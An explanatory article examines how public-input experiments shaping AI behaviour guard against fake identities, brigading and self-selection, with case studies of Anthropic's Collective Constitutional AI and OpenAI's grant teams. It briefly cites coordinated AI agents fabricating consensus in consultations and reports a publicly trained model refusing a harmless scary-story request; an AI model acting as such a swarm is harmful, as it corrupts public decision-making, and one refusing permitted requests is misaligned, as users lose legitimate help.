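# Fake Identities, Brigading and Sampling in Public Input Experiments for AI

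## What are democratic input experiments, and how can the wrong people come to count in them?

In a democratic input experiment, members of the public say how an AI system should behave, so that their answers can shape it. AI companies and civic groups have run such experiments since 2023, mostly online and mostly about chatbots. *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), a call for grant proposals from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, suggested questions such as when an assistant should give medical or legal advice and how far it should adapt to a user's tastes. The Collective Intelligence Project's *We should all get to decide what to do about AI* (2023) announced a series of "alignment assemblies", its name for public input processes on AI, with OpenAI and its rival Anthropic as the first partners. The organisers thought market incentives among a few firms were a poor way to determine what the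 public wants from the technology.

Without such exercises, the developers write the rules themselves. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a written "constitution", and OpenAI keeps a document called the Model Spec on how its models should behave. Lawfare, an outlet on law and security, observes that no democratic process stands behind these documents, despite what the word "constitution" may suggest. Public input has changed this only slightly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research, concluded that the big AI companies have clearly explored these methods but do not seem to have meaningfully adopted them. That is a little unfair to OpenAI, which accepted some changes to its Model Spec after a public survey in 2025 and still says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it invests in this kind of public feedback. But OpenAI said in its 2023 call that it did not intend the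 first experiments to bind anyone.

### From a vote to a rule

Several steps lie between a participant's click and a model's behaviour, and the organisers make choices at nearly all of them. They decide whose views they want and recruit people. The participants vote on statements or rank sample answers. Staff then remove duplicates, nonsense and statements that training could not put into effect. They keep the statements with enough support, merge those that overlap and reword the result as instructions. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a process in which, for instance, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Such instructions are used in a training method called Constitutional AI, in which an AI system judges possible answers against the written list and its judgements replace human feedback.

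OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey in which about 1,000 people ranked four candidate answers to each of several prompts. Researchers and a reasoning model looked for places where the rankings departed from the Model Spec and drafted amendments. An internal review then adopted some amendments, deferred others and set the rest aside. In this design, a participant's rankings can change the wording of the Model Spec only if OpenAI's staff agree.

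Staff review offers limited protection against manipulation. A reviewer will reject an absurd statement even if a thousand fake accounts support it, but has no reason to reject a sensible-sounding statement with a comfortable majority, and cannot tell from its wording whether that majority is real. Much therefore depends on the steps before review. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), which applies the theory of collective choice to AI, similarly argues that public control depends on who takes part at which stage and on how organisers turn input into influence.

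Several exercises, including Anthropic's, have collected votes through Polis, an open-source website that its makers, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, describe in *Polis* (2021). Participants open a page with a question and see one short statement at a time, written by another participant or the organiser. They click agree, disagree or pass. They can also add statements of under 140 characters, but they cannot reply to anybody, which makes it harder to drag the conversation off topic. Nobody has to vote on everything, although the software's analysis leaves out anyone who has voted fewer than seven times. Polis sorts participants who voted alike into opinion groups, then shows which statements divide the groups and which are popular in all of them (a score called group-aware consensus ranks the latter). Moderators can take statements down. What is known about who cast a vote depends on the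 organiser, who can let people sign in through a social media account or embed the conversation in a website that already holds records of its users. The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit that maintains the software, reports on its page *Polis* that conversations have had as few as 40 people and as many as 40,000.

### One statement, four problems

Suppose a company opens a Polis conversation to anyone with the link, and one statement reads, "The AI should tell users the maximum dose of any prescription drug." If every adult in the country voted, 40% would agree and 60% would disagree. So far 1,000 people have voted, and they happen to have split the same way, with 400 in favour and 600 against. The company will adopt any statement that more participants support than oppose. Real exercises use more demanding scores, but a simple majority keeps the arithmetic short.

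The owner of an online pharmacy wants this rule and registers 201 accounts under different email addresses. The tally is now 601 to 600. One person among 1,001 has cast a sixth of the votes and reversed the result. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, in which one actor uses many identities to gain more influence than one person should have.

Clicking through 201 accounts is tedious, so the owner may leave it to a language model, which can vote at irregular hours and write a differently worded statement from each account. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn of groups of AI agents that coordinate, imitate how people behave in communities and fabricate a consensus. Automated respondents are a separate problem from multiple accounts because they don't need anyone to coordinate them. If the company pays participants, 201 strangers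 who don't care about drug doses might each register once and let software answer for the fee. If the software agrees and disagrees at random, support rises from 40% to about 42%, and the statement still fails. The distortion is much larger for unpopular views. If only 2% of the real participants support a statement, the same 201 random respondents raise its apparent support to 10%.

The same result is possible without the pharmacy owner or the software if the moderator of a patients' forum posts the link and asks members to vote for the statement, and 201 do. Each is a real person with one account who means what they say, and the tally is again 601 to 600. This is brigading, in which real people organise to enter a consultation together and push one result. It is less clear than in the pharmacy owner's case whether they have done anything wrong. In its 2023 call, OpenAI named manipulation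 by special interest groups as a danger but also asked applicants to give small groups more say on matters of significant concern to them, and the patients' forum fits both descriptions.

Who counts as the wrong people depends on what the organisers want to claim. Small and colleagues describe how facilitators in Taiwan used Polis in 2015 to discuss the regulation of Uber. The facilitators deliberately invited taxi drivers and Uber drivers along with passengers and the general public, and close to 2,000 people took part. This was a sensible way to recruit for finding out what both camps could accept. It would have been a bad way to find out what share of Taiwan's population wanted Uber, even though the facilitators stopped recruiting once numbers matched those of an ordinary opinion poll.

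A larger sample doesn't correct for self-selection either, which can happen without fraud or organisation because people who care most about an issue are more likely to take part. Suppose 40 of every 100 adults support the dosage rule and 60 oppose it, but supporters are twice as likely to follow the link. There will then be 80 supporters for every 60 opponents among the participants, so 57% will agree with the rule. If supporters were only 1.5 times as likely to follow the link, the result would be a tie. Recruiting ten thousand volunteers in the same way would give 57% again, with a smaller margin of error but no closer to the true 40%. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), a paper on choosing the people whose feedback trains a model, describes the result as systematic misalignment, with the model reflecting the values of a narrow, self-selected group.

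A flawless identity check would guarantee that every account belongs to one real person who holds no other. In these tallies, it would cut the pharmacy owner's 201 votes to one, and the statement would fail by 401 to 600. It would also remove accounts that software runs with no person behind them. Strangers could still prove who they are and then let software answer, so the check would only limit automated votes to the number of people willing to do this. The patients' forum would keep all 201 of its votes and still win, and the volunteers' result would stay at 57%, since every volunteer was genuine. An organiser who reports that all participants were verified has therefore addressed the worry about fake identities, but not brigading or self-selection.

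### Why an open system cannot rule out fake identities

Even the narrower job of excluding fakes is harder than it looks. *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper by Douceur, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, formally sets out the standard argument. The paper is about networks of computers that store or process data for one another, but its reasoning also applies to accounts on a consultation website.

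An organiser who never meets the participants sees only messages under different names and has to work out whether two names belong to different people. Douceur allowed three sources of evidence: a trusted authority, the organiser's own tests, and the word of other participants. Without a trusted authority, the organiser has to rely on the other two.

The only direct way to prove that two accounts belong to two people is to set a task that one person could not perform alone, such as a pair of puzzles that together need more computing power than one participant has. But an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant the organiser is willing to admit can pass the test ρ times (rounded down to a whole number). A pharmacy owner with 201 times the computing power of the cheapest phone gets all 201 accounts, and making the puzzle harder only excludes people who have the cheapest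 phone. Unless everyone takes the test at the same moment, the attacker can also solve one puzzle, register, and use the same machine for the next puzzle, with no upper limit on the number of accounts.

Vouching is no more secure. If newcomers can enter once *q* existing members vouch for them, an attacker who gets *q* false accounts past the organiser's tests can use them to vouch for as many more as they like. Even an attacker with the resources for only one account can create several if the honest members run their tests at different times. The attacker passes under one name with one set of *q* members, under a second name with a separate set, and so on. With *C* honest members, this yields *C*/*q* accounts, rounded down, so a system with 1,000 honest members that requires five of them to vouch for each newcomer would let in 200 false identities.

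Douceur concluded that these gaps close only if all participants have nearly the same resources, everyone tests everyone at once, and each identity needs more participants to vouch for it than there are cheats in the whole system. He thought no large distributed system could meet those conditions.

Unlike the networks in the proof, a consultation has an organiser, who can appoint an authority. Many consultations already rely on one implicitly. Douceur's example was a storage system that told its members apart by their internet addresses, and so depended on the body that allocates those addresses. Similarly, a consultation that accepts one vote per Facebook login depends on how well Facebook polices duplicate accounts. Having an authority does not by itself solve the problem. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* treats trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate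 false identities completely, but adds that someone must still ensure that each person gets exactly one certificate, and that Douceur gave no method for doing so.

The alternative is to put a price on each identity. An attacker can still create fakes, but no more than their budget divided by the price. Reversing the vote would cost the pharmacy owner $20.10 at ten cents an account and $4,020 at $20 an account. Charging money also avoids the timing problem, because an attacker can reuse a computer once it has solved a puzzle but cannot spend the same dollar twice. Unfortunately, honest participants face the same price, and some will stay away.

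### Samples, panels and weights

Neither an authority nor a price will make the participants resemble the public, so organisers have to borrow methods from survey research, which has its own vocabulary.

A sampling frame is the list of people, addresses or phone numbers from which researchers draw participants, such as all household addresses, an example given by the polling company Gallup. In a probability sample, everyone on the frame has a known, non-zero chance of being invited. IASS (2014), the international association of survey statisticians, explains that statisticians use those known chances to draw conclusions about the population from the sample. In other samples, the chances are unknown and may be zero for some people, according to *Nonprobability Online Survey Samples* (2023) from AAPOR, the American association for opinion research.

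An opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed up with a survey company to answer questions for pay. It has no sampling frame, and OPRE (2024), a research office of the US government, points out that people without internet access cannot join one. They are probably a small part of the group who would never join. Researchers build a quota sample by recruiting people, without random selection, until they have set numbers by age, gender or other traits. Survey companies often fill these quotas from opt-in panels.

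Weighting means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population on chosen traits. If people under 35 are a quarter of the country but half of the sample, each of them counts as half a person and everyone else as one and a half. This corrects the balance of ages, but it corrects the balance of opinion only to the extent that the young people who answered think like those who did not. In the dosage example, suppose 40% of every age group supports the rule and supporters are twice as likely as others to take part. Every age group in the sample then shows 57% support, so weighting by age can't change the figure. Pew Research Center's *Weighting Online Opt In Samples* (2018) stresses how many decisions researchers have to make, beginning with which traits to match. Quotas have the same problem, and *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*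 calls them imperfect proxies for values.

### Where a defence can act

Organisers can intervene at three stages: when they decide who may enter, when they select participants, and when they count the answers.

Rules on entry, such as identity checks, fees and private invitation links, mainly affect the pharmacy owner and the software. A private link may also slow down the patients' forum until a member with an invitation shares it.

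In a probability sample or a civic lottery, organizers invite people at random, so wanting to take part no longer secures a place. In a civic lottery, they then draw at random from those who accept, balancing the draw to match the population. The forum's moderator can urge members to vote but cannot get them invited. Random invitations reduce self-selection but don't eliminate it, because people can decline, and those who decline may differ from those who accept.

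At the counting stage, organisers can weight responses, discard suspicious accounts, or require support across opinion groups rather than a bare majority. *'Generative CI' through Collective Response Systems* (Ovadya, 2023) notes that systems like Polis could adjust their results when participants differ from the larger group they represent, much as pollsters do. This adjustment requires information about participants that an open link does not collect. The votes themselves are a poor substitute, because 201 extra clicks on "agree" look much the same whether they come from a pharmacy owner, a forum or 201 unconnected members of the public.

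## How did Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI choose, check and count its participants?

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) asked the public to help write rules for a chatbot. They recruited participants through a survey company, PureSpectrum, rather than an open link, and asked it to find about 1,000 US adults who matched the population on age, gender, income and geography. Huang and colleagues report that the team had considered advertising on social media, publishing opinion pieces, asking people they knew, and starting with groups such as Black in AI whose members could recruit others. Any of these would have favoured people who already cared about AI or knew the organisers.

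Huang and colleagues call the final sample of 1,002 people representative, but they report no random selection, so it was in effect a quota sample, probably drawn from opt-in panels. They could not balance it by race because they depended on PureSpectrum's tools for tracking demographics, and they do not list education among the traits they balanced. CIP announced the result as the work of "a representative group of 1,000 Americans". Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) is fairer, claiming only that the team sought a "roughly representative" sample.

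Recruiting through PureSpectrum did more to keep out organised groups than any later step. The moderator of a patients' forum could not have sent 201 members to vote, because participants had to come through the company. A few members might already have been on a survey panel, but too few to matter among 1,002 people. Recruiting this way did less to prevent fake identities. Someone with five panel accounts might have entered five times, and PureSpectrum was better placed than Anthropic or CIP to notice.

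### The screening questions

Candidates first answered two multiple-choice questions. One was about which topics they had discussed with friends or family in the past month, and the options were the economy, generative AI or ChatGPT, TikTok, the 2024 elections, or none of these. The other was about which news articles they had read in the past four months, and the options included generative AI or ChatGPT, food, the US economy, social media and music. Only people who chose generative AI or ChatGPT both times could take part.

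The team added this filter because trial runs without it had gone badly. One trial participant proposed a rule that began, "The first time you have a chance at the top is the second one". Huang and colleagues attribute such statements to confusion in their blog post, but call them "spammy" in their paper. Confusion and spam are different problems. A confused participant needs a better explanation, and the team tried other ways of educating people before adding the filter. A participant rushing to collect a fee will type anything, even if they know a lot about ChatGPT. The proposed rule reads like a series of accepted suggestions from a phone keyboard, which suggests that the participant was in a hurry.

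The filter gave some protection against careless or automated respondents because the questions did not reveal which answer the team wanted. Someone who picked one answer at random for each question would have had a 1 in 30 chance of passing. But if the form allowed several answers per question, anyone who ticked every box would have passed, and Huang and colleagues do not specify whether it did. The filter did not protect against organised groups, whose members would have been more likely than most people to have talked and read about AI.

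### Did the screening bias the sample?

Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter "would not overly bias the resulting sample", since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. The figure comes from Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans have heard of ChatGPT* (2023), a survey of 10,701 adults from a panel that Pew recruits by random sampling of home addresses. It doesn't support the assumption very well, because the filter required both a recent conversation and a recent news article, which is much more than having heard of ChatGPT. Only 18% of adults had heard a lot about ChatGPT, 39% had heard a little, and 14% had ever used it. The share of adults who could pass the filter was therefore probably well below 58%, although interest may have grown after March. Huang and colleagues do not report how many people the filter turned away.

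Even a pass rate of 58% would be little help in estimating bias, because the error also depends on how much support differs between the people the filter keeps and those it leaves out. The error equals that difference multiplied by the share of people left out. Suppose 85% of people familiar with AI support a statement, against 65% of everyone else. A filter that keeps only the first group would overstate support by about 8 percentage points if it left out 42% of adults, and by 16 points if it left out 80%.

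Familiarity also varied by education and race. Pew Research Center found that about 79% of people with a postgraduate degree had heard of ChatGPT, compared with 41% of those with a high school education or less. The figure was 78% for Asian adults, about six in ten for White adults and roughly half for Black and Hispanic adults. Balancing the sample by income would have corrected some of the difference in education, since income and education are correlated, but the team had no direct control over either education or race. The outlet Democracy Technologies accepted that the filter had a practical purpose but likewise questioned how representative the resulting group was.

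Later evidence is mixed on whether people who know AI well want different things from it. Anthropic (2026) published a survey of 51,993 people from the online panel of the polling company YouGov, this time with quotas and weights that included education and race. Among those who used AI at work every day, 54% feared that it would displace jobs, compared with 70% of those who did not use it at all. Yet 74% of the heaviest users wanted the government involved in AI, almost the same as the 71% of all respondents. The questions were about fears and regulation rather than how a chatbot should answer, so the results are only a rough guide to the 2023 exercise. They suggest that the filter could have moved some results by many points and left others unchanged. It probably mattered little for a rule such as "AI should be respectful", which hardly anyone opposes, and more for statements that divided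 people.

### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

People who passed the filter entered a modified version of Polis, which contained 21 seed statements that the team had written as examples. Participants could add their own statements only after casting 30 votes, or after voting on everything available if there were fewer than 30 statements. The team wanted to reduce duplicates and nonsense, and the rule suits that purpose because people who have read 30 statements know what others have already proposed. It was a weak defence against manipulation, because casting 30 votes takes a person a few minutes and software almost no time. The rule also did not limit voting, so an attacker who wanted to push up an existing statement could have ignored it.

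Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. CIP alone moderated the statements, using criteria set in advance, and kept 275. The moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, and hateful or irrelevant statements, including requests that training could not meet, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". They rewrote statements where they could, for example changing "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users". Moderation improved the quality of the list but did not address fake or organised votes on ordinary statements.

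At least nine of Huang and colleagues' 21 seed statements reappear in the final 75 principles, either nearly word for word or merged with similar statements from participants. They include the seeds about threats and aggression, torture and slavery, and giving information without confidence that it is valid. This gives some reason to doubt the team's view that the seeds were unlikely to have made a material difference because only the first few voters would have been especially likely to see them. Participants voted for the seeds that were kept, so the team did not impose them, but it had a larger part in writing the public's constitution than the phrase "public input" suggests.

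Polis found two opinion groups among the participants. To choose among the 275 statements, the team ranked them by group-aware consensus, which multiplies the groups' estimated agreement rates. The scores ran from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70. Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the team went down the ranking until it had 95 ideas from the public as well. It wanted the two documents to be similar in length and density, to reduce the risk that training would fail. This produced an effective threshold of 0.723, which was not based on any theory about how much support a rule needs.

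A statement could reach that score with about 85% agreement in both groups, or with everyone in one group and 72% of the other. A majority was not enough, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a paper on law and AI, describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority". Democracy Technologies reports that 56% of participants agreed and 25% disagreed that the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities, and that a statement about rectifying historical injustices split them 58% to 27%. Neither statement became a principle. The threshold would also have hindered an organised campaign for a cause that appealed to only one of the two groups, but it would have given much less protection against a campaign for something that both groups already found fairly agreeable.

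Each statement also received far fewer votes than there were participants. Even if every recorded vote went to one of the 275 surviving statements, each received an average of 139, or about 70 from each group if the groups were equal in size. With 70 votes and 85% agreement, the margin of error in each group is about 8 percentage points. So even if every participant was genuine and honest, the data could hardly distinguish a statement that failed with the median score of 0.70 from one that passed with 0.723.

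Three people then independently combined statements that expressed similar ideas and resolved their disagreements. After rewording, 75 principles remained. Combining duplicates gives modest protection against organised groups, since fifty people who submit the same demand in different words get only one principle, but it treats fifty unconnected people who independently think of the same rule the same way. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better, and were unsure that they had made the right choice.

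### Checks on identity

Huang and colleagues collected no names and identified each participant only by a random ID, which protected privacy but could not show that two accounts belonged to two people. They do not explain whether PureSpectrum verified identities or looked for duplicate accounts, or whether the voting page blocked visitors who got the link from someone else. They report paying at least $15.50 an hour to the workers who later evaluated the models, but do not report what the 1,002 participants received, so it is hard to judge how much the payment would have tempted people with several accounts.

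Huang and colleagues say in their blog post that they processed the raw data "to remove invalid participants and comments", and they published the code and the data from before and after this step. They do not explain in the post or the paper what made a participant invalid. It could have been a repeated ID, a failure to vote on enough statements, or something else.

Inconsistencies in the published numbers suggest that the team may have removed 92 people, or about 8% of the original participants. Huang and colleagues report an average of 34 votes per person, but 38,252 votes divided among 1,002 people is about 38. DailyAI, a news site, gives the number of participants as 1,094, which brings the average to just under 35. Most likely, the raw data included 1,094 people, and the published average, and perhaps the vote total, dates from before the clean-up. Removing 92 people would be a substantial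 change in a process where some statements passed or failed by a few votes, so the paper should explain why they were removed.

Everyone who remained after screening counted equally. Huang and colleagues chose not to use demographic information in their analysis, partly for privacy and partly to avoid claiming to speak for particular groups. They therefore applied no weighting, so any imbalance left by the quotas and screening affected the results. Their reasons are reasonable, but the decision also prevented them from checking whether, for example, one of the two opinion groups was much younger than the other.

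### What the votes changed in the model

Anthropic trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one using the 75 public principles and the other using the company's own 58. They scored almost the same on tests of language understanding and mathematics, and human raters found them about equally helpful. On harmlessness, the raters favoured the model with Anthropic's constitution by a barely statistically significant margin, equivalent to winning about 53 comparisons in 100. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability and religion. Its answers to political survey questions were 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of real Americans than the other model's, whatever the Americans' politics. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public's model more often declined to give an opinion.

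Some individual answers differed clearly in ways the averages do not show. When the team asked for a very scary story about death, the model with Anthropic's constitution wrote one and the public's model refused. One of the public principles was "Choose the response that is least scary." When the team asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why it was not, while the other declined to take a view. Two of the researchers wrote prompts to bring out such differences, so these examples do not show how often the models diverged in ordinary use.

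Someone who captured part of the sample might have been able to influence the model with a single principle. If training used all 75 principles equally, each would decide about one training comparison in 75, which may be enough to make a model refuse a harmless request. The principle would not have to look suspicious. The public constitution includes an instruction to prefer answers "most likely to go along with the flow of conversation and questions without filter". Nothing indicates that anyone planted it, but a group that wanted a chatbot with weaker safeguards could have asked for the same thing, and both the moderators and the scoring let it through. Another principle favours answers that resist tricks to get around the rules, and Huang and colleagues did not tell the model how to settle conflicts between principles.

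The damage from a captured sample would have been small, because Anthropic kept the model as an experiment and did not offer it to the public. The exercise had a limited effect on the company's products. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024) lists Constitutional AI among the methods used to train the Claude 3 models. For those models, the company added one principle that it credited to this research, on respect for disability rights. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its earlier list of principles with a 79-page constitution, according to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*.

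## How did OpenAI's grant teams and its later surveys recruit and count people?

Anthropic and CIP ran one exercise with one set of rules, whereas OpenAI paid ten teams to try different ones. Its May 2023 call offered each team $100,000 to build a prototype, run it with at least 500 participants and publish a report by 20 October. The eight factors for judging applications included robustness, which covered measures against trolling and fake accounts, and a preference for processes that could run online rather than in person. Running a process online makes robustness harder to achieve, because an organiser cannot tell how many people are behind a list of email addresses as easily as they can count people in a room.

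OpenAI received nearly 1,000 grant applications from 113 countries, according to its summary of the program's lessons, *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). A committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts on democratic governance chose ten teams, whose members came from 12 countries.

OpenAI (2023) describes the projects in the repository where the teams shared their code. Deliberation at Scale put people into small video calls with an AI facilitator. Democratic Fine-Tuning used a chatbot to draw out participants' values, and Case Law for AI Policy collected judgments on particular scenarios from experts and lay people. Rappler, a news organisation in the Philippines, linked online discussions with offline ones. Ubuntu-AI built a platform for African creative workers, and Recursive Public adapted a method from Taiwan. The remaining four, Collective Dialogues, Aligned, Generative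 Social Choice and Inclusive.AI, used very different methods to decide how much each participant counts.

### Rules that require support from every side

*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes the writing of three policies for AI assistants, on medical advice, vaccines, and wars and conflicts. The team recruited participants through Prolific, a company that pays its members to take part in online studies, and used its tools to match their samples to the US census. These were quota samples from an opt-in panel. For each policy, 200 to 300 people first discussed the issue, another sample commented on a draft, and about 1,000 people voted on the final version. Participants earned $12 to $15 an hour. Each policy took two weeks and cost around $10,000.

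As in Anthropic's exercise, the panel made it hard for an organised group to send its members to take part. Konya and colleagues do not describe any identity check of their own when they explain their recruitment, so they probably relied on Prolific to guard against duplicate accounts.

The discussions took place on Remesh, a platform where participants answer an open question in their own words and then vote on one another's answers. There are too many answers for each participant to vote on them all, so Remesh uses a language model and a statistical model to predict the missing votes. The agreement rates for written answers are therefore based partly on predictions. For each policy, just over 1,500 people cast nearly 100,000 votes, or about 65 each.

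Konya and colleagues then scored each answer by its support in the demographic group that liked it least. If 90% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans agreed, and every other group fell between them, the score was 60%. GPT-4 turned the highest-scoring answers into 30 to 40 possible clauses, and the facilitators picked 7 to 15 of them. Experts from the facilitators' personal networks suggested revisions before the public saw the draft.

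This rule makes it hard to push a divisive clause through, because an attacker would need extra votes in every group that dislikes it. Blocking a clause is much easier. Suppose 250 people take part, 25 of them belong to one religious group, and 80% of every group supports an answer. If five more people falsely claim that religion and vote against the answer, support within the group falls from 20 out of 25 to 20 out of 30, and the answer's score drops from 80% to 67%. If the score were based on overall support, the same five votes would lower it only from 80% to 78%. Such an attack is difficult to organise on a paid panel, but the rule would be risky on an open website where people describe their own demographics.

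The final policies had 75% to 81% support overall and at least 70% in every demographic group. These voters had read educational material and a list of arguments for and against the policy. Konya and colleagues also asked for people's views before and after they evaluated the individual clauses, and support rose every time. The study aimed to measure informed opinion, so its figures probably overstate how many Americans would support the policies if a pollster called them without this preparation.

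The team Energize.AI also looked for agreement across divides with its platform, Aligned. Shaotran, Pesok and colleagues (2023), in *Aligned*, report that initial tests with 680 participants produced 30 guidelines with 93% overall support. The repository describes the platform's scoring as a "community notes" algorithm, after the Twitter feature that shows a note when people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Such a rule should stop a group whose members all vote alike from getting a guideline approved on its own. It is weaker against someone with many accounts, who could split them between opposing sides on other topics and then have them all support the same guideline. A process that selects guidelines for broad agreement should end up with guidelines that most participants like, so the 93% figure is less impressive than it looks.

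### A statement for every fifth of the participants

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) presents a method meant to keep disagreements visible. It produces a short list of statements, each representing an equal share of the participants. The pilot in the current version of the paper is about abortion policy, but the method would work the same way for a chatbot's rules.

A sample of 100 US residents described their views at length and rated five example statements on a scale from 0 to 6. GPT-4o used each person's answers to predict their ratings of other statements. To produce five statements for 100 people, the procedure searches for a statement that some group of 20 would all rate as highly as possible. It assigns that statement to the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings and repeats the search among the remaining people.

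Fish and colleagues proved that this procedure satisfies a condition they call balanced justified representation. With *n* participants and *k* statements, if at least *n*/*k* people would all rate the same statement, say, 5 or more, then at least one of them receives a statement that they rate 5 or more. The proof assumes that the language model finds the best statements and predicts ratings perfectly. In tests, the model's predicted ratings were off by 0.93 points on average, and when two real ratings differed, it put them in the right order 87% of the time.

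The guarantee applies to organised groups as much as to anyone else. If 25 people with identical demands joined 100 others, they would be a fifth of the 125 participants. The procedure would then have to include a statement that at least one of them liked as much as the group's own, leaving four statements for everyone else. One person with 25 accounts would get the same result. A smaller group might still get a statement but would not be guaranteed one. This is roughly the opposite of the Collective Dialogues rule, under which a small group can block a proposal but would struggle to get one adopted.

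To test the result, Fish and colleagues recruited a second sample of 100 US residents and matched 20 of them to each of the five statements. Of the 100, 84 thought their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well". The margin of error for 100 people would be about 7 percentage points even if the sample were random. *Generative Social Choice* (2025), a follow-up, evaluates its statements by having a language model estimate how fully each one captures a participant's opinion. This is cheaper than asking people, but it means the model is used both to produce the result and to evaluate it.

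### Voting tokens and email addresses

In *Inclusive.AI*, Sharma, Kwon and colleagues aimed to reach groups that such exercises often miss, particularly people with visual impairments and people from the Global South. They report results from 183 participants. OpenAI had expected 500, but the University of Illinois' *Engaging Underserved Populations in Democratic Decision-Making on AI* lists the report as interim. Half the participants were from the United States and half from the Global South, including Bangladesh, India and Pakistan.

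In other respects, the participants were far from representative of these populations. About 77% were under 35, 73% had at least a bachelor's degree, and 52% used an AI assistant almost every day. The report's section on participants and recruitment gives these figures but does not explain how the team found people.

Participants signed up by email. The software created a cryptocurrency wallet for each account and put voting tokens in it. A wallet's signature on a vote proves which account cast it, but not that the account's owner has no other wallet. Someone with three email addresses could have obtained three sets of tokens unless the team had another way to detect duplicates. Sharma and colleagues mention Sybil attacks as a problem that blockchain-based organisations are still trying to solve.

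They were more interested in how people would react to different voting systems. Participants considered what an image generator should do with a vague request such as "A nurse is helping a CEO", then voted on four options. The software randomly assigned them to one of four versions of the vote. In two versions, everyone had the same number of tokens. In the other two, a fifth of the participants held 80% of the tokens, so each of them had 16 times as many as each of the other participants.

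The versions also differed in how tokens became votes. Under weighted voting, 16 times the tokens meant 16 times the votes. Under quadratic voting, votes equal the square root of tokens, so four tokens give two votes. This would cut the advantage from 16 to 4 if both people divided their tokens among the options in the same way, but anyone who could spread their tokens over several accounts would avoid this reduction.

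In the first round, with 102 participants, the option of tracking and applying each user's preferences received the largest average share of tokens in all four versions, between 30% and 34%. The voting method had more effect on a less popular option, using additional information about the user, which received 15% to 16% of tokens under quadratic voting and 25% to 28% under weighted voting. Participants rated quadratic voting with equal tokens as the most democratic version. Those ratings are useful evidence of whether people would accept the system, but not of whether it could withstand someone with several accounts.

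Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2024) later used the same platform with a conventional paid panel for *Aligning AI with Public Values*. They recruited 114 US residents through CloudResearch, paid them $30 each, and asked how an AI system should interpret a video of a presidential debate. Only people who used generative AI could take part, and nobody was over 54. Democrats outnumbered Republicans by 51% to 22%. Providing more specific facts was the most popular choice in all four versions of the vote, with 33% to 43% of tokens. Each version had only 27 to 30 people, so the differences could easily be chance. The paper discusses the danger that a few large token holders will dominate such votes, and suggests randomly selecting a rotating panel of participants as a possible remedy.

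### The people the grant teams could not reach

Some of the ten teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that more optimistic people tended to be more supportive of AI models' behaviour in general. OpenAI does not report the size of the difference or which teams found it. A sample can meet its census quotas and still draw the more optimistic members of each group. This could explain part of the strong support for the Collective Dialogues policies, although Konya and colleagues do not report a comparison that would show whether it does.

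Most teams also struggled to recruit people with little or no internet access, because the available recruitment platforms rarely reached them. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that their process works only for populations that are mostly online and comfortable with technology. They suggest using voice calls, messaging apps and help from people on the ground to reach others. Rappler also describes difficulty finding participants across the digital divide and people who were less optimistic about AI.

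Meeting people in person solved only part of this problem. Rappler's team held focus groups both online and offline, but speech recognition software worked poorly with languages such as Tagalog and Hiligaynon, so participants' views could still be recorded wrongly. Ubuntu-AI offered to pay African creative workers for contributing information about their designs and backgrounds. Payment gives people a reason to take part, but also a reason to register twice. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* includes bias in participant selection among the main challenges that such experiments revealed.

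Many teams reported that public opinion changed frequently, even from one day to the next, and OpenAI took this as a reason to consult people more often. Some of the apparent change may have come from sampling. Two random samples of 250 people could easily differ by 8 or 9 percentage points even if public opinion had not changed, and online recruitment may also bring in different kinds of people on different days. OpenAI's summary does not explain how the teams distinguished these effects from real changes of opinion.

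Every Collective Dialogues session included a small group who strongly believed that AI assistants should never refuse certain questions. OpenAI describes them as a minority that majority voting would override. That is probably accurate here, since the participants came from a paid panel, but on an open website the same voting pattern could also come from an organized campaign.

### A thousand people and the Model Spec

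OpenAI responded to the grant programme by forming a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its models. A survey it published in August 2025 drew on about 1,000 people who lived in 19 countries and originally came from more than 50. Participants had to read English, but could explain their choices in their native language. OpenAI acknowledges that the English requirement and other criteria introduced selection bias. It does not say where it found the participants or whether it checked that each person took part only once.

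About a third of the participants lived in the United States, which has around 4% of the world's population. To correct for this, OpenAI would have had to give each American a weight of about one eighth, and it does not mention using weights. The survey is better evidence of what a varied group of English readers thought than of what people worldwide want.

Each participant ranked the answers to between 5 and 20 prompts, and OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly on political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Organised groups would also have strong reasons to take part on these subjects if they could get into the survey.

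The team turned the disagreements into proposed amendments in two ways. In one, a reasoning model drafted changes and tested whether they would bring the Model Spec closer to participants' rankings. In the other, a researcher drafted changes after reading the responses, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether they agreed with the final proposals.

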